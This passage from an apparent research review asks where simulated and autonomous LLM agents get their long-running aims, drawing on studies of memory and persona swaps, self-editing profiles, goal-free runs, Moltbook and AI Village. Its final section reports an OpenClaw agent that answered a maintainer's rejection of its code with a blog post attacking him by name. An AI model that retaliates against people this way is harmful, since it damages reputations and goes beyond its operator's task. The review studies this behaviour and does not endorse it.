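(0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187) = 0.417 / 0.711 ≈ 0.59

The same calculation for the persona swap gives 0.53. Alisch and colleagues describe both results as about 60 percent of the way to the donor. The memory transplant had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, so memory probably has a slight advantage here, but neither memory nor persona dominates.

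Memory changed the answers even though the persona text stayed in the system prompt throughout, whereas in Smallville it can drop out of the prompt. But these are questionnaire results, which provide little evidence about projects.

### Agents that continued with someone else's past

The researchers also put altered agents back into the running world. These live transplants moved both the agent's memories and its conversation history, the record of its earlier turns. Each continuation lasted about a day, with the other agents unaltered.

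The authoritarian agent had stopped doing anything by the end of the original run. An ordinary agent given the authoritarian agent's memories and history also took no action on any platform in 24 hours, compared with 49 actions in a continuation where it kept its own past. The authoritarian persona took 4 actions and read 9 items when given the ordinary agent's past, after doing nothing with its own. The inactivity depended mostly on the memories and history, so the persona text alone can't explain it. A plausible reason is that the history contained repeated inactive turns, and language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts.

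A second pair is more informative because both agents were active. Leonard had mainly kept in touch with Mary, and Jacquelynn with Lakesha. When the agent with Jacquelynn's persona received Leonard's past, it sent 1,148 messages addressed to particular agents, compared with 53 in its normal continuation. All 53 went to Lakesha. Of the 1,148, 10 percent went to Lakesha and 37 percent to Leonard's former partners.

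The agent with Leonard's persona and Jacquelynn's past still wrote only to Mary, because its account still followed her and her posts kept arriving. But it now answered in private messages, as Jacquelynn would have, instead of public posts. Mary sent it no messages after the transplant, compared with 574 in the normal continuation, though she sent 30 to the agent that now had Leonard's past. The memories and history thus changed how the agent communicated, while its surroundings still affected whom it heard from.

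Alisch and colleagues also ran a continuation in which they swapped only Leonard's and Jacquelynn's persona texts. They then averaged the donor-likeness index separately for each kind of swap.

| Measure | Memories and history moved (4 agents) | Persona swapped (2 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages or public posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Narration before acting | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Traits expressed in the text | 0.53 | −0.05 |
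| Actions per hour | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Items read per hour | 0.9 | 1.0 |

"Narration" is the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, and its similarity to the donor's is judged by vocabulary. Agents given the donor's past produced narration more like the donor's and chose the donor's medium. Agents given the donor's persona text became about as busy as one would expect from the donor, but their narration did not become more like the donor's.

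The persona still had some influence on style. When an agent was given someone else's past, its messages moved toward the donor's wording but stayed closer to the agent's original wording. Alisch and colleagues suggest that the persona affects the wording, while the past determines what an agent says and to whom. If the same is true of projects, a pharmacist with a composer's memories might continue composing but describe the piece like a pharmacist.

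### What the transplants can't separate

All twenty questionnaire pairs had the same authoritarian donor, and all came from one world, one model and one persona bank. Another donor might have a persona that outweighs memory, or the reverse. The live averages are weaker evidence still, because they come from four agents in two pairs, and only one of those pairs also had a persona swap. One agent with a new past had an index of 4.7 for its message rate, which means it went far beyond its donor. With so few agents, a single result like this can dominate an average.

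Memory is also hard to separate from persona, because agents in this study write their own memories, and the persona influences both what they do and what they think worth recording. Alisch and colleagues give the example of an anxious agent, which would be more likely to note that others had ignored it. Transplanting the authoritarian agent's memories therefore also transfers some of its persona.

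Researchers could get around this by using the ten repeated worlds. The same agent started each world with the same persona but had different experiences, so they could exchange memories between two copies of one agent. If Jacquelynn had organized a reading group in one world and not in another, they could test whether memories of the group were enough to make the second copy continue it. Any effect would come from Jacquelynn's experiences, since both copies would have the same persona.

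Memories can also keep shaping an agent's behavior after its persona text changes. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment with GPT-4.1-mini. The agent's original self-description called for careful reasoning that acknowledges uncertainty. An edited version called for short, decisive answers with few caveats, and the agent built up memories while using it. When the original description returned but the memories stayed, the agent did not go back to its earlier behavior. It still favored quick action, and its answers matched the restored description poorly.

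The experiment measured style, and the model may simply have imitated the decisive answers in its memories. Stored plans and work records could likewise keep a project going after someone deleted it from a soul file.

### Agents that can edit their own profiles

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite their personas. The simulation puts 25 agents, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert with too little water for everyone. Each agent has an original profile that never changes and a current profile that starts as a copy, which the agent can edit. Both list values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and the agent sees both on every turn.

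Many of the starting goals could lead to long projects. Sela, a teacher, wants to find her scattered students and teach them to survive. Lithen, a former scribe, wants to rebuild a network of trust and honored debts. The setting makes some of these goals difficult, because no other profile describes one of Sela's students and an agent dies if its water runs out.

An agent can edit its profile only when it reflects. As in Smallville, reflection starts when the total importance rating of new memories reaches a threshold. The model then reads both profiles and the most important memories before deciding whether to change anything. Its instructions allow a change only if the experiences have genuinely changed the agent, and include a note that most reflections change nothing.

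Ng and colleagues tested three thresholds, with one run of 40 turns for each.

| Reflection threshold | Agents that revised their profile, of 25 | Average turn of first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 |

Only 8 of the 75 agent histories included a revision. A lower threshold gave agents more opportunities to revise and produced more revisions, so the rate partly reflects a setting the designers chose. The low rate may also reflect the instruction to expect no change. If a design asked agents to update their goals every evening, revisions might be routine.

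In a separate set of nine runs of up to 300 turns, agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, with 27, concerned self-deception. For example, Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." These boundaries may not have come from experience, even though the starting profiles and reflection instructions never use the term "self-deception." The instructions ask each agent to compare two versions of itself and consider whether it has changed, which may prompt it to admit to self-deception. The model might also make such admissions in many other settings.

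A no-persona control would help tell these explanations apart, but Ng and colleagues say they have not yet run one. They also want to compare the desert with a world that has plenty of water, and to hide the original profile during reflection.

Their results also show that a longer profile is easy to misread. In one run, the seven agents with ruthless personas had nine more boundaries between them at the end than at the start. After the researchers merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest by content, the net increase in boundaries that protected others was one, so the raw count overstated any moral improvement. Mire started with no boundaries and added five, four of which were about itself or had no moral content.

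It is unclear whether any goals changed. Agents could edit their goals, but Ng and colleagues counted only changes to boundaries and do not report a revised goal. The program saves every agent's first and last profile, so the goals would be easy to compare. So far, the simulation is evidence that agents occasionally add rules for their own conduct, but not that they replace the aims their personas gave them.

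### Advocates who gave some ground

Agents can also adjust a position without editing their persona. In *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated thirty residents debating a proposed waste incinerator. Ten were environmental advocates, ten supported economic growth and ten were neutral. A newcomer, scripted by the researchers, argued for one side over 19 of the 21 steps. Afterward, the agents rated their own positions from 1 (economic growth) to 7 (environmental protection).

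The environmental advocates had an assigned position of 7. In one set of interviews with GPT-4o agents, after emotional appeals about jobs and livelihoods, eight of the ten advocates moved to 6. These eight also acknowledged an economic concern, but rated their trust in the newcomer at only 3 out of 7. One of them, Chelsea Warnes, still put the environment first but now wanted sustainable jobs as well. She found the newcomer's concerns valid but his tone confrontational.

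Zhang and colleagues call this selective stance accommodation. To qualify, an agent has to move at least one point toward an opposing argument, stay on its assigned side of the midpoint and acknowledge a concern the argument raised. The definition does not require low trust. A ninth advocate also moved to 6 but mentioned no economic concern, so the researchers did not count him.

Such a shift could change a project without ending it. Suppose Chelsea had spent a week campaigning against the incinerator. After hearing the newcomer, she might add a plan for jobs in recycling. The campaign would still serve the aim in her persona, but someone who had read only the persona would be less likely to predict the jobs plan.

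The argument may not have caused all of the movement. In ten repeated runs without conversation or a newcomer, the thirty residents ended an average of 0.84 points from their assigned positions, compared with 1.11 with the emotional economic appeals. GPT-4o may therefore tend to moderate an assigned position when an interviewer asks about it. The averages cover all three groups, so they can't show how far the advocates alone would have moved without the newcomer.

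The wording of the question mattered too. When other interviews after the same kind of appeal made agents choose one of three groups, six environmental advocates chose the neutral one. An advocate who would have answered 6 on the longer scale might call herself neutral when the only other choices are the two sides. The average movement also depended on the model. It was never more than 0.20 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but about 2 points with Llama 3.1 8B.

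### A new partnership in a café

The second simulation by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to showing how experience could start a joint project. Ten GPT-4o agents and a researcher's character spent 75 steps in a café. Two of the agents were Mason Liu, who worked there, and Jonas Müller, a tourist. Neither appeared in the other's starting description, and they exchanged no direct messages in the first 50 steps. In the last 25 steps they exchanged 25 direct messages, more than any other pair.

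Most of those messages were about how the group should work together. At step 67, Mason proposed frameworks that would combine adaptability with shared goals. He suggested structured collaboration at step 69, and at step 71 Jonas wanted to turn the main points into practical actions. They later discussed metrics and documentation. Jonas also objected that too much structure could get in the way of progress. Seven other agents wrote to one or both of them during the last fifteen steps.

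The starting descriptions gave little reason to expect this partnership, but the researchers had intervened shortly before it began. At steps 51 and 52 they added a scripted argument between two other agents about order and freedom, with instructions on how the agents might respond, and at step 56 they added a tense silence. Words about coordination appeared in 3 of the 441 messages before these events and in 37 of the 194 afterward. The events may well have supplied the topic, though they included no instruction for Mason and Jonas to work on it together.

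There was only one run, so we also cannot know whether the same two agents would have come together again. If the owner and the cleaner had proposed the same frameworks in another run, the scripted events or the model would explain the topic better than anything in Mason's or Jonas's past.

The exchange resembles a project in some ways, since a shared aim recurs and later messages build on earlier ones. But the quoted proposals never specify what the group would make or do. A schedule for the café's staff, for example, would have given the frameworks a purpose, and later actions could have shown whether anyone was working on it. It is unclear whether Mason and Jonas started a project or only talked about how one should run.

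### Little sign of social influence on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook seem to change much less. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts, using embeddings to measure how far their average meaning had moved. It included only agents with at least ten posts. The shift was usually modest, and it was smallest for the most active agents. Agents that did change moved in different directions and did not become more like the forum as a whole.

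Li and colleagues also looked for two kinds of social influence and found no evidence of either. If agents learned from feedback, their next posts should have resembled their most popular recent posts more than their least popular ones, but they didn't, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on a post didn't seem to influence an agent's later posts either. On average, the twenty posts after a comment were no closer in meaning to the post commented on than the twenty before it.

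The researchers suggest that an agent's direction comes from its model or its initial prompt. That would be consistent with the persona having a strong influence, but the study varied neither the model nor the prompt, so it can't show which matters more. Wilson and colleagues summarize earlier research on Moltbook as showing that behavior depends mainly on the soul file, but the measurements by Li and colleagues don't establish that.

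An agent's posts can also stay stable whether or not its project changes. An agent that wrote about the same garden every day for a month would show little change because it had a long-running project. An agent that finished one composition and started another might look equally stable, because all its posts would be about music. A change of project would show up clearly only if the new subject was very different from the old one and the agent wrote about it.

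*MoltNet* (2026) reports more change. It followed about 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes. Their posts matched their stated personas only weakly at first, and the match declined as they interacted. Agents also adopted the habits of particular communities.

The two studies disagree about how much agents respond to others, but they measured different things. Li and colleagues tested whether agents moved toward their own popular posts, while *MoltNet* measured how far agents were from their stated personas. An agent described as a gardener could write a popular post about tomatoes and then start writing about philosophy, which would move it away from its persona but not toward the post that earned the upvotes. Community habits could also spread within small groups without making agents more like the whole forum.

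The inertia on Moltbook can be reconciled with the transplant results. A transplant gives an agent a past that conflicts with its persona, whereas an agent ordinarily produces much of its own past by acting on that persona, and often writes the memories too. An agent with a gardener persona has mostly memories of gardening, which tend to keep it gardening. Memory can therefore strongly influence behavior and still produce little change over time. For experience to replace an aim, something probably has to bring unfamiliar material into the agent's past, such as a demanding colleague, an emergency or a researcher who swaps the memory files.

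### Changed self-descriptions and changed projects

An agent can rewrite its description of itself without changing its behavior. Hale, a water trader in the simulation by Ng and colleagues, started with the goal of controlling the price of water. In one run, Hale revised its profile five times. It added that it had failed its own boundaries, distinguished looking busy from really changing, and finally described itself as capable of self-deception. It completed no trades during the run. Its profile became much more elaborate, but there is no sign that it made progress toward its original goal or adopted a new one.

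Hale's case is also unusual because Hale survived long enough to reflect. In six of the nine runs, it died before reflecting. Agents that live longer have more chances to rewrite themselves, so the published revisions come disproportionately from survivors.

The opposite happened to the agent with Jacquelynn's persona and Leonard's past. Its persona text stayed the same, but it wrote to different agents and sent more than twenty times as many messages, a change that nobody could have seen from the text alone. Neither agent had a documented project, but their cases are a good reason to record descriptions and activities separately.

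A changed description can still affect later work if the program puts it into every prompt. If an agent adds "I am writing a history of this forum" to its soul file, every later session will start with an aim that the person who set up the agent never wrote. Wilson and colleagues did not let their agents edit their own soul files because other OpenClaw agents with that permission had drifted from their original personalities. MJ Rathbun, an agent discussed in a later section, may have drifted in this way.

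The desert simulation already collects some of the data needed to study this. On any turn, an agent can write one line about what it is trying to do, and the line stays in the agent's prompts until the agent replaces it. Ng and colleagues save these intentions but do not analyze them. Readers could mark which intentions lasted for many turns and whether the agent's actions served them, then check whether each intention changed before or after the agent's profile did. If the intention changed first, that would suggest the new profile described an activity the agent had already taken up, whereas an earlier profile change might have helped to cause the new activity.

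Swapping persona text and memories between agents could test more directly which of them sustains a project. Researchers could stop Smallville when Eddy Lin is halfway through his composition and start several copies from that moment. Some would keep his memories but receive his father's persona text about running the pharmacy, and others would keep Eddy's text but receive his father's memories. Unaltered copies would show how often Eddy finishes the piece anyway. The program would have to rebuild the summary at the top of each planning prompt, since an old summary could reintroduce the composition to a copy meant to have lost it. If the copies with Eddy's memories kept composing for several days while those with only his persona text did not, his memories would be sustaining the project, even if his seed text had started it.

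## What do agents pursue when they are given no persona?

If agents often start a project without any persona text, that project is weak evidence of a persona's influence, even when it suits the character. Few simulations include a no-persona control that would reveal such projects. Wilson and colleagues' control agent still had a default soul file, and Ng and colleagues have not yet run their desert simulation without personas. The best evidence of what agents pursue without a persona comes from studies in which they had no task and almost no description of themselves.

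### Eighteen runs without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the model could reason, use its tools and write a final answer, which became a private note to itself for the next cycle. It could store and search memories that lasted the whole run, and message a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. It could not run code or act on the outside world. The system prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."

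Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns.

| Model | Built projects | Ran experiments on itself | Theorized about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Three of the six models followed the same pattern in every run. A random shuffle of the eighteen labels would produce at least three such models only about 1 percent of the time. Szeider set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to between 0 and 0.2, so repeated runs of a model may have been more alike than at ordinary settings. But a low temperature doesn't guarantee the same result, since Grok 4 ran at 0 and showed all three patterns.

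The categories are also less distinct than they appear in the table. One Grok run counts as a project because the agent built a system for simulating emotions, although Szeider notes its philosophical undertones. One Gemini run counts as theorizing, although the agent turned its ideas into a design for a "Generative Hypertext Engine". An agent that spends ten cycles on a theory of its own identity may also have a project in this report's sense, because the aim recurs and organizes smaller steps. The patterns differ more clearly in what the agents worked on than in how long they kept at it.

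### From ant colonies to a new algorithm

The second o3 run provides the most detailed account of a project that began without a persona. In its first cycle, the agent set itself the goal to "build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration" and soon chose ant colonies as its subject. It outlined how ants behave and how computer scientists imitate this behavior. In ant colony optimization, simulated ants look for good routes through a network and mark them with "pheromone", named after the chemical that real ants leave. Later ants prefer routes with more pheromone, but it evaporates, so the colony can abandon a route that stops being useful.

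In cycles 3 to 5, the agent examined how such algorithms fail and proposed a second, negative pheromone to mark bad routes. It wrote out an algorithm that divides a route's attractiveness by 1 + τₙ^γ, where τₙ is the amount of negative pheromone and γ controls how strongly it counts. The divisor is 1 when a route has no negative pheromone and grows as more is added.

The agent then analyzed a two-route network to find out when pheromone levels would settle and when they would oscillate. It connected its idea to reward shaping, a way of guiding a learning program with extra rewards and penalties, and concluded that negative pheromone could work as a soft shield against dangerous actions. In cycles 8 and 9, it planned a test in a simple grid world and wrote the simulation in Python.

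The agent couldn't run the program, so in the last cycle it worked through the code step by step and predicted what would happen. It found four bugs, including a missing evaporation step and a possible division by zero, and planned to fix them next.

This is a project, since each stage used the results of earlier ones and the aim lasted all ten cycles. The agent's prompt didn't describe it as a computer scientist. If it had, an observer would probably have credited the project to that description. The agent predicted the algorithm's results without testing them, so the run doesn't show that the algorithm works.

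An agent's underlying model seems to be a better predictor of the kind of activity it pursues than of the subject. The agents in all three GPT-5 runs built something, but one kept refining a design while another made a system for managing personal knowledge. In a 2026 lecture, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider lists spreadsheet templates, data formats and daily rituals among the things agents produce when they follow this pattern. A persona might therefore affect which project a GPT-5 agent chooses, even if the agent would have started some project without one.

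### How much persona the prompt contains

Szeider's agents had a minimal persona. Their prompt begins, "You are an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration." This short seed text gives them an identity and a purpose. The o3 agent's first aim repeats the words "continuous exploration". The prompt did not imply the agent's work on ants, but it practically stated the broader aim of exploring something.

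The agent also learns from the prompt that it exists in cycles, writes private notes to itself and has memories that persist. These facts help it operate the program, but they also give it plenty to theorize about. One Opus agent described the consciousness it might have as "punctuated, cycle-based, memory-integrated", which closely follows the prompt's description of how it runs. If the prompt had been about a house and a garden, an Opus agent might have theorized about something else.

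The operator's replies also influenced what agents pursued. When one Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the experiment was about "what emerges when an agent has freedom". The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. The operator approved its definition and supplied examples, and the agent built a model of itself around the idea. To test that model, the agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It started by reading its own notes instead, so it decided to predict broader types of action in future.

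In the Opus run that Szeider describes in detail, the operator questioned a connection the agent had drawn to Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof. The agent then turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories of consciousness. Later, it asked what winning would mean in their exchange, and the operator replied, "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal." The agent's final theme became the idea that limited time creates meaning.

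The models that built things sent far fewer messages to the operator. On average, o3 sent 0.7 messages per run, Grok sent 2.0 and GPT-5 sent 2.3, compared with 5.3 for Gemini, 7.7 for Opus and 8.3 for Sonnet. An agent that is studying itself may have more questions for the person who set it up, but the answers may also keep it on that subject. Runs without an operator would help to separate these two effects.

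All six models received the same prompt, so it can't explain why they differed, though it could explain what they had in common, such as the general interest in exploring. Szeider didn't vary the wording, so it's unclear how many Opus agents would still have theorized about themselves if the prompt had only described the tools.

Szeider also gave each finished history to all six models and had them rate their own experience on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (full human level). Grok rated itself 1.0 when given its own histories but 9.3 when given Sonnet's. A model's account of itself evidently depends on the history it is given, much as in the memory transplants by Alisch and colleagues. Running the new models for another ten cycles could also have shown whether an Opus agent would keep developing o3's ant algorithm.

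### A shorter prompt and many more runs

A larger study found far fewer projects. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models one of three open-ended prompts, the shortest of which was "Do what you want." None described the agent's character or purpose. The agents could read and write files, run simple Python programs and stop whenever they chose. Some had a nearly empty folder. Others had the working files of a public service, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables, with unresolved problems an agent could notice and work on.

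The researchers counted the runs in which an agent produced a file or gave itself a task within 50 turns.

| Model | Nearly empty folder | Public-service files |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 18.3% |
| Each of the other six | 0–1.3% | 0–4.4% |
| All ten models | 16.0% | 18.7% |

Even these figures overstate how often agents started projects, because creating an empty file counts as starting one. More than half of Apertus's runs with public-service files produced only generic filler. In a typical run, Llama spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folders, created four empty folders and wrote the same sort of placeholder file three times. Across all the public-service runs, including some with an explicit task, agents spent 84 percent of their turns looking around, often rereading files.

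With the public-service files, agents in about a third of the open-ended runs said they needed an instruction. This fits the helpful-assistant role that many chat models play by default. The agents had no way to contact a user, so the study counted a run as inactive even if its agent would have asked what to do.

Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model in both studies, and it behaved differently in each. In Szeider's runs, it investigated itself for ten cycles. In Kozachek and Srivastava's, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped, in one case at turn nine. The studies used different prompts and different programs. Szeider's program ran the model again after every answer and used a template for reflection and planning, so an agent that finished one task had to start another. To keep a lasting aim, an agent may need a program that repeatedly prompts it for a next step. Persistent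 files can also help. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that sets its own tasks and can use saved files to continue a project across runs.

The ten models are mostly small or fairly old, so current frontier models might do much more. But the differences between them are good evidence that the model matters. Models that produced the most in the nearly empty folder also tended to produce the most with the public-service files (rank correlation 0.79). The setting also had some effect, since Claude Sonnet 4's rate tripled when it had records to work with.

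Training can also change what a model does without a task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in three environments without instructions and measured what share of the important places, objects and situations they discovered in 100 steps. A small model, Qwen3-4B, found 28.5 percent. After further training that rewarded it for completing tasks, it found 18.8 percent. The paper measured exploration rather than projects, but an agent that explores less will come across fewer things to work on.

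### The same project in run after run

A model may have a favorite project as well as a favorite kind of activity. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Changkun (2026) repeatedly gave Claude a clean computer and no goal. He expected random results but didn't get them. *What Agents Build When No One Is Watching*, a blog post by extrasmall0 in the voice of an AI agent, reports that Claude built Conway's Game of Life every time, over dozens of runs. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to simple rules, which can produce complex patterns.

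This is an informal experiment, but the same subject appears elsewhere. Szeider's Opus agent used the Game of Life to think about its own intentions, and a Claude agent in a public experiment programmed the game during a week in which it could choose its own goal. If a simulated mathematician running on Claude built the Game of Life, the project would fit her persona, but it would also be something Claude seems to build without a persona.

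Such tendencies can spread to agents that use other models. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate twenty controversial topics, either with a copy of themselves or with another model. Copies settled into habits typical of the model, regardless of topic. In mixed pairs, some models influenced their partners much more than others did. Claude Haiku, for example, drew its partners into commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. These are habits of style and opinion, but a project typical of one model might also spread to agents running on another in a mixed group.

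### Ten identical agents on an empty grid

Agents that start out the same can become different without persona text. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, placed ten agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. All used the same small model, Llama 2, and started with no personality or memories. They differed only in their numbers and positions. In each of 100 steps, an agent sent a message to any agents within five squares, rewrote a summary of its situation, and moved one square or stayed still.

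The agents soon behaved differently from one another. Those that met others often stayed in place, while some that remained alone kept moving. Their answers to a Myers-Briggs personality test diverged too. At the start, nine of the ten had the same type. By the end, all ten had changed type, and there were five types among them. Many of the initial scores were close to the middle of a scale, so a few different answers could change an agent's type.

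Conversation explains part of this divergence. The researchers ran ten simulations for each of several message ranges, including zero, where no agent could hear another. Agents at range zero still ended up with different personality types, but with fewer of them. Small differences in position and random word choices were apparently enough to start some divergence, and messages added to it.

Takata and colleagues measured the agents' movements, emotions, hashtags and personality, but not their aims. The printed memories are more informative about aims than the personality scores. After the first step, agent 0 wrote that it did "not have any specific goal or objective at this time". At step 10, it suggested looking for a hidden treasure, and six steps later it claimed that the surrounding trees formed a kind of map. By step 100, its memory described an alliance of all ten agents searching for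 the treasure, with rotating leaders, regular check-ins and agent 0 in charge of investigating the trees.

The grid contained no treasure or trees. The model made them up, and the agents repeated them to one another. Still, agent 0 acquired an aim that no persona text had supplied and that recurred for much of the simulation. It is less clear whether the aim organized any actions, because the agents could only talk and move. The account of an alliance is also doubtful, because one of the ten agents had not been in any group since the first step.

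The imagined aims seem to have differed more between groups than between individuals. One group talked about treasure and trees, another about a cave and a hill. Agents in the same group could have quite different personality scores while pursuing the same treasure. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can develop individual styles without personas than that they can develop individual projects.

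Later work on identical starts has the same limitation. Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, gives each agent a table, P, with the probabilities of moving between states such as calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic. After each step, the agent's reflection R changes the table:

Pₜ₊₁ = Normalize(Pₜ + η Δ(Rₜ))

Δ(R) is the change specified by the reflection, η is a small number that keeps each change gradual, and "Normalize" makes each row of probabilities add up to 1 again. An agent that happens to act impulsively can become more likely to do so in future. In 30 repeated simulations without a language model, initially identical agents developed stable differences, but agents whose reflections left the table unchanged did not.

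Liu then used a DeepSeek model to let such agents speak. They described themselves in distinct ways, and groups of five tended to agree on one central member and reject another. But these differences concern temperament and social position. Nothing in the table makes an impulsive agent more likely to write music or campaign for mayor. Liu also cites a study by Takata's group in which agents took on different roles in deciding whether to visit a bar that might be crowded. Such roles can last, but they are closer to routines than to projects.

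### Free weeks in AI Village

AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which agents using different models share a group chat. Each has its own computer and internet access. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent's prompt contains information about its situation and tools, its self-written memory, recent events and the current goal. He mentions no persona text. The organizers usually set a new goal each week but regularly let the agents choose their own.

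AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) covers one such week in October and describes the work of four agents whose models Szeider had also tested.

| Model | Szeider's three runs | Free week in AI Village |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Built projects | Archived AI research papers |
| o3 | Built projects | Worked on a program that fetches NASA's picture of the day |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Theorized about its own nature | Compared online courses, wrote an AI governance framework and made a timeline of AI |
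| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Theorized twice, experimented on itself once | Tried to build a news tool, then made a news digest |

GPT-5 and o3 built things in both settings, but Opus and Gemini mostly stopped studying themselves once they had the internet and an audience. The organizers had also asked the agents to avoid documents, spreadsheets and reports of supposed software bugs, and to use the wider internet. Those instructions may have been enough to turn an agent away from philosophy.

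In December, the agents' choices were closer to Szeider's patterns. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to correspond with people about philosophy, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 built elaborate systems for managing their email. But the opening message had suggested emptying their inboxes as a side task, so the email systems may have come from that suggestion rather than from anything typical of GPT models.

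The opening message probably also influenced what the agents did in the free week in February 2026. It reminded them of the park cleanup they had just organized and announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest-serving agent, would soon retire. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that agents then made toolkits for community cleanups and a collection of the retiring agent's lessons. Other projects have no such obvious source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays on the problems of groups of AI agents, and Claude Opus 4.6 started a timeline of the Village's history, which other agents helped expand to 487 events.

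The organizers encouraged activity as well as freedom. The February message asked agents not to "sleep, wait, or monitor", and in October Binksmith had repeatedly reminded them to stop waiting around. Without such messages, some of these agents might have behaved more like the idle ones that Kozachek and Srivastava observed.

These accounts are useful for finding examples, but not for estimating how often a model chooses a project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries of all three weeks, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes. Most models also had only one agent. The two Opus 4.5 agents, which used different programs, chose different work in February. One compiled documents about the Village's past, while the other helped a researcher write an invitation for people to set up their own villages.

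By then, many of the agents had long histories. After about 40 actions, an agent writes down what to remember, and that text appears in its later prompts even when the goal changes. Shoshannah Tekofsky, who helps run the Village, argues in Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests* that agents can develop their own persona by deciding what goes into this memory. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes an "archival panic" in which agents leave essays, handoff notes and poems for their future selves. If an agent has recorded for months that it looks after the Village's history, it will read that before it chooses its next goal. Its memory then works much like a persona text, although nobody wrote one for it at the start.

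## Do agents pursue aims that their persona text does not imply?

One explanation for an agent's surprising aim is that the persona text already contained it in outline and the model filled in the details. Szczesny takes this view of Moltbook in *When LLM based software refers to you as my human*. OpenClaw's templates call the user "your human", and its identity file instructs the agent to start figuring out who it is. On this view, agents that post about existential dread are doing what their instructions led them to do.

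Besides the persona text, an agent's aims may come from the model, the setting, other agents or chance. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), which covers 27,269 Moltbook agents, describes religion as emerging "organically" there. It leaves open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or reproducing patterns from their training data, but either would be a source other than the persona.

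### What counts as implied

The first explanation can't be proved wrong if "implied" only means that someone can connect the aim to the text afterward, because the same text can then be used to explain very different behavior without predicting any of it. If John Lin started cataloguing birds, a reader could link that to his love of helping people, since other visitors to the park might enjoy the catalogue. If he closed the pharmacy and refused to see anyone, the same reader could conclude that helping people had worn him out.

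Asking for predictions in advance removes this freedom. Suppose 100 people read one agent's seed text, 100 others read different seed texts, and all of them write down what the agent will do. If 12 people in the first group and 3 in the second predict the aim the agent later pursues, its seed text probably implies that aim, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time. The other 88 people in the first group did not predict the aim, so an implied aim can still surprise most readers.

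The result also depends on the comparison texts. An angry blog post may be much easier to predict from a combative persona than from a shy one, but no easier than from other combative personas.

A persona might cause an aim that no reader foresees, because the model links the two in a way that people don't. This would be consistent with the first explanation, and a persona swap could reveal it, but the persona text still would not imply the aim.

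Blind tests of this general kind are feasible. Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026), in *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, built five personas from 41,300 Moltbook posts and had them discuss agent autonomy for nine turns. Their test matched 75 percent of the messages to the right persona, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. But the messages came from a short discussion, and may be much easier to match to a persona than a choice of project is.

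### MJ Rathbun's assigned project and its attack

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts, that he had written up the problem as practice for new programmers and that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions.

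According to Willison (2026), whose post is also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent replied that Shambaugh's prejudice was hurting matplotlib. It linked to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog that accused him by name of gatekeeping. The agent later published an apology.

The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator said they had told the agent to find bugs in scientific open-source software, fix them and submit the fixes, and to set itself regular reminders to look for projects and respond to comments. Contributing to scientific software was therefore a long-running project that came from the operator's instructions. The soul file calls the agent a "scientific programming God", which would also have made this project predictable, but the persona isn't needed to explain an aim that the operator assigned.

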